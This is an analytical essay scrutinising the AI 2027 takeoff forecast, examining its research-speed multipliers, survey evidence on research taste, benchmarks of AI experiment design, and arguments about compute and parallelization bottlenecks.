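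The next step is to have 30 times as many workers. They can't divide every task among themselves, but they can put more thought into designing each experiment, monitoring it as it runs and interpreting the results. They can also pursue work that needs few chips, such as theory or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Kokotajlo and Lifland brainstormed such uses and settled on a speedup factor of 3, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.

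Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by another 2.5 because every SAR is as good as the best researcher. A small survey of their friends at AI companies suggested that a company staffed entirely by its best people would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median people. Real companies have a mixture of both, so they take the square root of 6.25, which halves the number of doublings. Finally, they reduce the total because the SARs are mostly copies of one another. The forecast gives the low end of this last factor as 0.25 in one place and 0.28 in another. The high end is 0.95, and the midpoint is about one half.

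Together the steps give 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139. Correcting the arithmetic raises the result to about 29, which is negligible given the width of the interval.

### The interviews that give 24

The last method starts with the five interviews that Forethought published. The interviewees imagined that AI had replaced each employee at their company with 30 copies, equally skilled but thinking 30 times faster. In this scenario, compute would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies. The interviewees estimated how long a given amount of progress would take.

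| Interviewee | Speedup of a past project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years of progress in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 years in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 |

Most of them thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said experiments already wait for chips. Another thought progress would slow once the company had used up the easy improvements, unless it also got more compute. The more optimistic answers relied on better planning, a possible change of paradigm, or AIs coordinating better than people do in large companies.

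Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the answers as a speedup of about 5. The geometric mean is 5.0 using each person's answer for the shortest period and 4.9 using the ten-year answers where available, so the choice of period makes little difference. The choice of people matters more, because without the third interviewee, who expected progress to go 20 times as fast, the mean for the shortest periods would be 3.5.

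This figure needs two adjustments before it can serve as the SAR's multiplier. The interviewees estimated the speedup in overall AI progress, about half of which comes from growth in compute that AI researchers would not speed up. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore double the 5 to get the speedup in software alone. Strictly, the software speedup should be 9, because the half that comes from compute still contributes at its normal pace. They then multiply by 2.5, since the AIs the interviewees considered were only as skilled as the employees they replaced. The result is 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

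### Do the two methods really agree?

Kokotajlo and Lifland trust these two methods more than the breakdown, and they settled on a speedup of 25 times. They were surprised at how closely the results matched, but the match is less impressive when the calculations are compared.

| What the estimate includes | Chain of hypotheticals | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of each employee, each 30 times faster | 7 × 3 = 21 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
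| All as good as the best researcher (× 2.5) | 52 | 25 |
| Less diversity (× about 0.5) | 26 | not applied |
| Published result | 26 | 24 |

The methods use separate evidence about the same situation only in the first row, where their estimates differ by a factor of two. That difference is well within their uncertainty, since the range for parallel labour alone is about 10 to 42. Still, it means the evidence supports an estimate of roughly 10 to 20 before adjustments, not two separate findings of 25.

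The next row can't help confirm the result because both methods use the same factor of 2.5. If the true factor were 1.25, the bottom of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range, both estimates would halve and still agree.

The discount for diversity then closes the gap, but only because AI 2027 applies it to the chain and not to the interview figure. The interviewees imagined copies of every employee, so their company kept all of its human variety. A company of SARs that are mostly copies of one another would lose some of that variety, so the interview figure should get the same discount, which would reduce it to about 12. One could instead argue that an SAR by definition has enough diversity of expertise to need no discount, in which case the chain would give about 52. Either way, the two results differ by a factor of two.

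*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the initial speedup from fully automated AI research at 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 25 is inside that range but about three times the median, and an estimate of about 12 would be closer. Part of the gap between 25 and 8 may come from different assumptions about the AI, because their SAR is a demanding case, with every copy as good as the company's best researcher.

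## How much could better research judgement speed up progress?

The multiplier rises from 25 for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). By definition, the SIAR has no advantage over the SAR in speed or numbers, and the company has no extra chips, so the tenfold gain has to come from better thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute it to research taste.

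AI 2027 argues that without better research judgement, a company of superhuman AI researchers (SARs) would run into sharply diminishing returns. It would have more labour than it could use, while its chips could run only so many experiments, each taking as long as before. To go faster, it would have to learn more from each experiment.

Suppose a company runs 100 experiments a year and five of them lead to improvements. A better judge might pick a different 100, of which ten lead to improvements. Progress would then double without any part of the work getting faster.

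### The survey behind the 250

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster a company would progress if it were made up of its best people rather than its median people. Before the survey, their own guess was 4 times. The median answer was 6.25 times, which they used for the SAR. For taste alone, the median answer was 3.25 times.

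The SAR's multiplier draws on the full 6.25, because an SAR is a better engineer as well as a better judge. For the SIAR they use only the 3.25, since engineering should no longer be scarce by then. The SIAR is two such gaps above the best researcher, so they apply the ratio twice:

25 × 3.25 × 3.25 ≈ 264

AI 2027 rounds this to 250. Squaring the ratio magnifies any error in it. If AI 2027 had kept its initial guess of 4 and given taste the same share of the doublings (about two thirds), the ratio for taste would have been 2.4 and the SIAR's multiplier about 150. With the full 6.25, the multiplier would have been almost 1,000.

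The figure of 25 may already include some of the tenfold gain. One of the two calculations behind it includes a factor of 3 for extra workers, partly because they could put more thought into each experiment. Better judgement would improve the same decisions about experiments, so the two gains probably overlap.

The survey also compares two imaginary companies. In a real company, a few of the best researchers set the direction for many others. A critic of the team's later model raised this against its assumption that a company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. The team replied that it had meant to try a different kind of average but had run out of time. The objection doesn't affect the 3.25 but would lower the SAR's factor of 2.5, which assumes that real companies are halfway between all-median and all-best.

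### Does the ratio hold beyond the human range?

In a company of 1,000 researchers whose taste follows a lognormal distribution, the best researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The SIAR is two more gaps of that size above the best researcher, at 9.3 standard deviations, a level that fewer than one person in 100 billion billion would reach. The forecast assumes that each standard deviation up to that level multiplies taste by the same factor. If 3.1 standard deviations multiply taste by 3.25, that factor is about 1.46.

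In the later model, the best researcher's ideas are 3.7 times as good as the median researcher's, so a mind nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good. The same critic had no idea whether that was true.

The team replied that its later model slows the growth of taste as it nears an upper limit. It also cited a survey with 12 respondents. It used the answers to calculate how much taste rises per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top, then divided that by the rise per standard deviation between the median and the top. A ratio well below 1 would mean that taste levels off among the best people. The median ratio was 1.01 assuming a field of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 assuming 100. The team advised taking this "with a huge grain of salt".

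This is mild evidence against levelling off within the human range. The two spans overlap, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Even if each standard deviation above the 90th percentile added half as much as one below it, the ratio would still be about 0.7. The answers also cover only people up to about 3 standard deviations above the median, while the forecast extends the pattern to 9.

### The argument for a thousandfold improvement

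Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that AIs at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best people. Their forecast requires much less, because the multiplier rises only 80-fold from SAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI). But the limit must still be well above the human range, because if the best possible judgement were only five times as good as the best researcher's, no amount of progress would produce the SIAR they describe.

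AI 2027 starts from differences in research taste among people. It estimates that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. It puts the company's best researcher about three times higher again, and says the average person could barely do AI research at all. It finds no sign in this pattern that the best people are close to a limit.

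AI 2027 then borrows Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. A pyramid that has stood for millennia, for example, will probably stand for millennia more. By analogy, the best taste any human could have might be as far above that of today's top researchers as theirs is above that of their ordinary peers. AI 2027 suggests that a population of a thousand or a million Earths would include someone with about ten times the taste of the best person alive, but calls this highly speculative.

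Finally, human minds are only a small part of the range of possible minds. An AI could have a larger brain, a different learning algorithm or a different architecture, so its limit should be higher still.

The first step is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The survey gives only a ratio between the median and the best, and many differently shaped distributions would fit that ratio. The comparison with researchers worldwide is a guess.

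If taste is lognormal across humanity, the best person on a million Earths would be only about 1.9 standard deviations above the best person on this one. If the company employs the 1,000 best people in the world at this work, the roughly threefold gap in taste between its median and best researcher is only about one standard deviation of the world's population. The best person on a million Earths would then be about 8 times as good as the best one here. If humanity is instead no more varied than the company's staff, that person would be only twice as good. With a thousand Earths, the best person would be between 1.5 and 3 times as good. The tenfold figure is therefore at the optimistic end, unless the distribution has a heavier tail than the lognormal one that the forecast assumes.

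Chess is evidence for the last step. Kokotajlo and Lifland note elsewhere in the forecast that Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess engines. But an engine can try millions of moves with very little computation, whereas an AI researcher needs scarce chips to test an idea. Also, even if a better mind is possible, a company with a fixed supply of chips may be unable to find and train it.

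Choosing experiments well can also help only so much. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, knowing in advance which one makes research at most ten times as efficient. To make research 1,000 times as efficient, the AI would also need far better ideas than people have, or the ability to learn much more from each result. That may be possible, but the spread of ability among human researchers is little evidence either way.

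### Does research taste go stale?

Another objection to the later model is that research taste comes from experiments. Researchers get a feel for what works by running experiments, or by learning from people who have. As the field moves on to unfamiliar systems, what they learned from the old ones becomes less reliable. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give an AI a good start, but only once. After that, its taste would depend on how many new experiments it could see and how much it learned from each.

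In AI 2027's median forecast, AIs take the company from SAR to SIAR in 0.3 years, which would take people 19 years with the same chips. The AIs therefore do the research with about one sixtieth of the chip time. They have to improve their research taste tenfold while seeing far fewer new results than people would, which would be hard if taste comes mainly from seeing them.

On the other hand, an AI could study every experiment its company has recorded and share the lessons with all its copies, whereas each person learns from a small share of the company's work. When coding takes little effort, small experiments also become easier to run, which gives both people and AIs more practice.

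In the team's later model, an AI's taste rises with effective compute, the model's measure of general capability, regardless of how many experiments the AI has seen. This assumes that good judgement carries over to new problems, an assumption researchers can now test.

### AI against human experts at designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured taste as a saving in computing power, which is also how the forecast uses it. The test consists of eight unpublished research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Both forecasters supported its design.

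The model under test proposes one experiment at a time but can't write or run the code. A separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, runs the experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result before the model proposes the next one. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same tasks with the same coding agent. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

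If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. A second measure compares how much the model and the expert had each improved on a crude solution by the end, regardless of speed.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
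| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

Claude Opus 5.5, released by Anthropic in September 2026, beat the experts at about a thirtieth of the cost. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months). Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model, because results vary enormously between tasks.

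These results count against the view that taste is only accumulated experience, since the models had never seen the problems. They also show that AI can do better than specialists at one part of research. But the baseline is the best of about three people on each problem, and those people may be better or worse than the median researcher at a leading company. The 2.3 therefore doesn't show how close Opus 5.5 is to a company's best researcher, let alone to an SIAR.

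The second measure shows a smaller gain. Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores in less than half the chip time but finished only 14% further ahead of the crude solution. This measure has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. A long research programme has to keep finding improvements after the easy ones are gone, so finishing further ahead matters as well as reaching a given score sooner.

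The problems are also tidier than most frontier research, because each one comes with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the score, so the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, whereas the strongest experts first measured how much results varied from run to run and later ignored any gain smaller than that.

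An AI grader also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so a single chip and 40 hours may be too little to develop one. The test measures how well AI refines and combines known methods, but a thousandfold gain would probably require new methods.

### Predicting results before running the experiment

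Accurate predictions would let a company skip experiments whose results it already knows. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempts. They compared the models' errors with the error from repeating the last score and the error that even a perfect forecaster would make because training is partly random. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. At the current rate, they would close 90% of it by around October 2030, which is much slower progress than the three-month doubling suggests.

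Specialised training may improve research judgement. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained to predict which of two ideas would score better matched or beat leading general models. The paper covers only language-processing benchmarks and does not establish how much the predictions would help someone choose what to research.

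*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether models can judge their own proposals. Six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, usually five at a time. The models predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the experiments in each group of five. Other AI agents then tried to run all the experiments, including those ranked last.

The models' predictions were better than using the average success rate. They were not measurably better than predictions from a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the proposals, so the extra reading and searching gave the proposing models no clear advantage. The models' top choice was the most valuable of the five experiments in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but picking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. AI judges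 decided which experiments were valuable, and no human researchers took part, so the test can't show whether people would have chosen better.

### Choosing what to work on

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, so it doesn't measure the ability to find good problems, which an SAR also needs. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what would happen if that ability improved as fast as the skill TasteVal does measure. With the recent trend and Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, the median date for ASI in the team's later model moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, and tests of how well AI chooses research directions give reason for caution.

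In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly in 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The estimated agreement among the researchers was 77%. The test scores models on agreement with experts, so it could count against a model that saw something they missed.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI research proposals with papers from 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, using only literature from up to the end of 2025. In their ideas, the proposals matched the 2026 papers 18% as closely as those papers matched one another. For the literature they cited, the figure was 26%. The proposals often took up the same tasks and general methods as the human papers, but rarely arrived at the same specific approaches or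 research plans.

The proposals that matched no human paper seem to have been mostly weaker ideas, rather than good ones that people had overlooked. Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and the unmatched proposals did worst. However, the models tested included older or cheaper ones, such as Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may understate what the leading models can do.

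Developers can also train models directly on signs of research quality. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes one model trained on citation counts to judge which ideas would have more impact, and a second trained to propose ideas that the first rates highly. The second model's ideas scored better than those of strong general models. Citations offer one way around the shortage of feedback on research decisions, but they measure attention from other researchers, which may not match how much an idea improves AI.

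Judging research ideas before anyone has tried them can mislead. Kanke cites two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues. In the first, experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. In the second, researchers carried out the ideas, and the AI ideas lost their advantage. The models that generated them are now well out of date, but tests that only judge proposals can still mislead in the same way.

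Studies can avoid this problem by having agents carry out the research as well. Kanke cites one such study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), as showing that agents are poor at judging when they have enough evidence. The study covers only two cases, so it can't establish how often agents misjudge this. Its finding does fit the TasteVal transcripts, in which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a gain.

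## Would limited computing power stop the acceleration?

In the takeoff forecast, AI research speeds up from 5 times the human pace to 2,000 times while the company's supply of chips stays the same. Critics doubt this for two separate reasons. Some parts of the work might be hard to automate and slow down the rest. Even if AI did all of the work, it might still have to wait for experiments, because a fixed number of chips can run only so many.

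### The tasks that stay slow

Amdahl's law limits how much research speeds up when coding gets faster, and it applies to the later milestones too. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast, even if the rest takes no time. A multiplier of 25 is possible only if at most 4% of the work continues at the old pace, and a multiplier of 2,000 only if at most 0.05% does, which is about one hour in a working year.

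This point is central to Steve Newman's essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He argues that such large speedups require AI to accelerate practically every detail of AI development, and that the forecast covers little beyond designing, running and analysing experiments. Developers also collect and clean data, write evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. Newman expects this list to grow as models become more complicated, and some of the new work to need experts from outside AI. He adds that engineers often run into Amdahl's law when they try to make a system just twice as fast.

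Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that an AI can raise output just by choosing better experiments. They conclude that if AI picks experiments that are *N* times as valuable, progress goes *N* times as fast, whatever happens in the rest of the process. Newman objects that this treats progress as the product of two factors, when a gain in one activity often does nothing for another. For instance, a company that can't tell good answers from bad ones on subjective questions will struggle to improve those answers, however well its other research goes.

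In the discussion below the essay, Newman gave a hypothetical example in which AI development consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is little help with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can speed up at most 100-fold.

A commenter named Ryan replied that this might be true of a superhuman coder (SC) but couldn't be true of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Even if an SAR is no better than a person at those 10 activities, it finishes them in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. Ryan compared AI research with pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no computing power. If a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians ran at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect mathematics to progress more than 1,000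 times as fast, even though mathematicians also do many kinds of work. He concluded that if AI research can't speed up that much, the reason has to be compute.

This exchange led Newman to concede that he had misread the milestones. He had pictured an "AI researcher" with a fairly narrow set of technical skills, whereas Ryan expected a superhuman AI researcher to match the best people at nearly everything except vision. Newman thinks 1.5 to 10 years of human work is far too little to get from a superhuman coder to an AI with such broad abilities, but he would expect smaller speedups from one with the narrower skills he had pictured.

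Lifland sided with Ryan, but called Newman's objection more sophisticated than the one the forecast had answered, because Newman allowed for multiplier effects and for companies changing which tasks they do. Lifland also expects AI to gain the harder research skills fairly soon after coding. He thinks research taste is a single general skill, and that months-long coding projects produce few easily checked results along the way, so training an AI for them is already much like training one for research.

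Lifland would treat data collection separately from the multiplier, but that would not shorten the time a company might have to wait for people to produce data. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to ease the problem.

Newman's argument therefore applies to the SC's multiplier of 5 and to the human-only time from SC to SAR. That step takes about four of the thirteen months in the median forecast. The argument does little to weaken the later multipliers for anyone who accepts that an SAR exists as defined. Ryan himself suspected that AI 2027's multipliers are too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. He expected a somewhat slower takeoff than the forecast's, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

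### How far labour can replace compute

Even an SAR can't make an experiment finish sooner just by thinking faster. The remaining question is how much extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Economists handle questions like this with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard one, in which the elasticity of substitution is constant:

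F = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*F* is effective research effort, *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour by people or AIs, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker.

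Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weight, and labour then rises 1,000-fold while compute stays at 1. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and effort rises to

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and effort rises only to

1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 1.998

Another 1,000-fold rise in labour would add almost nothing, because the compute term alone keeps the result below 2. The formula is now the same as Amdahl's law for a job in which half of the time can't be reduced.

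| Elasticity | Effort after a 1,000-fold rise in labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | none |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the multiplier, but that ceiling can be high. With equal weights, extra labour alone could in principle bring the multiplier to 25 if the elasticity were above about 0.82, and to 2,000 if it were above about 0.92. How far the elasticity is below 1 therefore matters more for AI 2027 than the usual question of whether it is above or below 1.

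AI 2027 never states an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, but one part of its calculation implies a value of exactly 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, partly from informal polls, that every tenfold cut in compute leaves researchers going 40% as fast. An elasticity of 0.5 fits the same 40% if compute has a weight of one sixth. Making everyone 30 times faster would then speed up research about 5 times, compared with almost 8 times at an elasticity of 1, and no amount of additional labour could raise the speedup above 6. AI 2027's figure at the same point in its calculation, before it adjusts for the quality and diversity of the AIs, is 21. Because both elasticities fit the estimate for a tenfold change in compute, that estimate can't show which one applies when the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) provides 900 times as much labour.

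### When would progress run away?

Whitfill and Wu then let research feed back into itself. The quality of the company's algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^φ × F^λ

where θ is a constant, φ measures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in one another's way. Better algorithms let the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, which raises F and speeds up the next improvement.

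If the elasticity is above 1, this loop produces explosive growth when φ + λ > 1. If it is exactly 1, fixed compute weakens the loop, and the condition becomes φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. If it is below 1, F eventually stops rising, so growth can be explosive only if φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause explosive growth without any AI.

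For the middle case, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts about two thirds of the weight on compute. This cuts the returns to research labour to about a third of what they would otherwise be, below the threshold of 1. The cut doesn't apply to AI 2027's own returns parameter, because Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate it from multipliers that already assume fixed compute.

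The acceleration could continue even when the elasticity is below 1, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. If the company keeps experimenting on models of the same ability, its chips can run a growing number of experiments, and both inputs grow together. This helps only if lessons from those models still apply to the much better ones the company is trying to build, and the gain disappears if every experiment has to match the latest model in scale.

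Whitfill and Wu ask whether growth becomes explosive, but AI 2027 only requires a multiplier of 2,000, which could then level off. Failing to meet the condition for explosive growth would therefore not refute the forecast. A ceiling of 2 or 16 would, unless AIs also learned to get more out of each experiment.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how four companies changed their mix of chips and staff as prices changed. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the periods they list add up to 25. If compute per worker rises steeply when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company can easily substitute one for the other. If it hardly changes, the company needs them in fixed proportions.

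The analysis has two versions. The baseline treats raw compute as the input. The alternative uses the number of experiments that the company's research compute could support at near the size of its largest training runs, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

| | Raw compute | Frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
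| Standard error allowing for unreliable data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| What it implies | Labour readily replaces compute | Labour can't replace experiments |

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. With the larger standard error, the range extends up to about 0.7, but even at that value the ceiling with equal weights would be roughly 6.

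The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of compute became much cheaper, and companies shifted their spending from people to compute, as they would if compute could replace people. But the largest training runs grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive. If people could have replaced such experiments, companies should have shifted their spending towards people. They shifted it towards compute instead, which suggests that people couldn't replace the experiments.

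Neither figure is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had a compute breakdown for only one company in one year, from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and every year. In the alternative version, this means assuming that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. It also leaves research compute with no variation of its own once the regression controls for training compute. The −0.10 therefore depends entirely on how staff numbers, which include people who do no research, moved with prices.

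The baseline has better data but a conceptual problem. If raw compute were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't change the answer, but doing so changes it completely.

The method also treats all labour as alike. Companies' spending can be used to estimate the effect of hiring more people of the usual kind, but companies have never been able to hire someone who thinks 30 times faster or chooses experiments ten times as well. Even perfect records from 2014 to 2024 would therefore provide little evidence about the effect of an SAR.

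Later theoretical work has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour but leaves it out of its model. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. In their model, though, higher economic output also pays for more research, whereas AI 2027 holds compute fixed.

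### Getting more from the same chips

One term in Whitfill and Wu's alternative version could allow the acceleration AI 2027 forecasts, even with limited computing power. They multiply the number of frontier-size experiments by a factor, *x*, that represents how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, *x* is 1,000, and the same chips can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. They hold *x* constant, which assumes that AIs extrapolate no better than people do.

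If AIs raise *x* tenfold, the effect in the production function is the same as having ten times as much compute. The ceiling rises tenfold, from 2 to 20 in the example with an elasticity of 0.5. Better research taste has the same effect if it lets a company learn ten times as much from each experiment, and AI 2027 relies on this for the tenfold step from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). A low elasticity is therefore compatible with the forecast for the later part of the takeoff, provided that taste can rise as far above the human range as Kokotajlo and Lifland believe. It is a bigger problem for the SAR's figure of 25, because most of that comes from extra speed and extra workers.

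In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Claude Opus 5.5 matched expert results with less than half the chip time. They describe this as evidence that better research taste makes each unit of experiment compute produce more progress. When they put their estimate of how fast taste improves into the AI 2027 team's later model, the share of simulations in which better taste alone keeps progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. That calculation extends a trend that began in December 2025 across the whole forecast, and it relies on an assumption about the parts of taste that their test doesn't measure.

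Companies can also shift to work that needs few chips, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect. One commenter on Newman's essay thought that AIs might quickly train very small models and find many methods that also work on large ones, noting that recent small models already beat older large ones. Newman replied that these discoveries might improve some aspects of a model but not others that matter. If he is right, computing power would limit progress again as soon as the easy gains from small experiments are gone.

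Kokotajlo and Lifland give more reasons to doubt that compute dominates progress. AI companies pay their best researchers extremely well. Their survey found a roughly sixfold gap between a company's best and median staff, assuming both have the same compute budget. And models have improved a great deal at constant training cost, although they attribute some of this to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output.

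High pay and the survey answers show that skilled labour is valuable at today's mix of people and chips, but not what the thousandth extra researcher per chip would be worth. Even if adding researchers soon stopped raising output, good ones would be valuable while they were scarce. The falling cost of a given ability is even weaker evidence, because companies' compute was growing throughout, and nobody has observed algorithmic progress continue for long without such growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute.

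### Can a million researchers work at once?

Besides a shortage of chips, the difficulty of dividing research among many workers could hold back a large AI workforce. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that most models of AI takeoff overlook this difficulty. Those models include diminishing returns, but each doubling of the workforce still speeds up progress by some constant proportion, so with enough researchers there is no limit to how fast progress could be.

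Trammell's counterexample is a factory that builds robots. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. Better tools could shorten the process. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let them test many changes at once. But at any given moment, only so many engineers can do useful work with the tools available.

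He calls these tools "parallelization technology" and assumes that effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools. If the tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

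Trammell sees two sources of the limit in AI research. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one shorter. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their work. AIs may coordinate much better than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from that.

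He gives no figure for the delay. He writes that how quickly the tools would improve is an empirical question that "has barely been studied". He suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when adding more agents stops helping.

AI 2027 relies less on adding parallel workers than the models Trammell has in mind. Kokotajlo and Lifland credit a 30-fold increase in parallel workers with only a threefold speedup, and the later multipliers come from better judgement, which Trammell lists among the ways around his limit. Experiments that must run in sequence are a more serious problem for the forecast. In AI 2027's description of a typical month, each team trains one small model a week. At that rate, people who spent 19 years getting from SAR to SIAR could run almost 1,000 such experiments in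 a row, each building on the last. The forecast's AIs have about 16 weeks, so they would have to either cut each experiment from a week to less than three hours or manage with far fewer.

Smaller experiments, early stopping and better guesses would all reduce the delay, and much research doesn't have to be done in a single sequence. But if reaching the SIAR takes even 50 successive one-week experiments, this step lasts about a year instead of four months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a related point about the time needed for one cycle of the feedback loop, in which better AI improves research and better research improves AI. Growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless that time quickly approaches zero. Even if it doesn't, growth can still be faster than exponential, which may be all that AI 2027 requires.

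### Who gets the chips?

A company could have enough compute for a fast takeoff and use it for something else. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Tülu 3, replied to AI 2027 in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He doubts that any company would give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of chips while everyone in the company is competing for them. Most of that compute goes to fairly predictable gains for the next model.

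He also thinks AI 2027 misjudges what holds research back. Teams make progress by exploring data, building intuitions and occasionally starting a large run on a hunch. While building Tülu 3, for example, his team found that a small dataset meant to teach the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have made by steadily raising one score.

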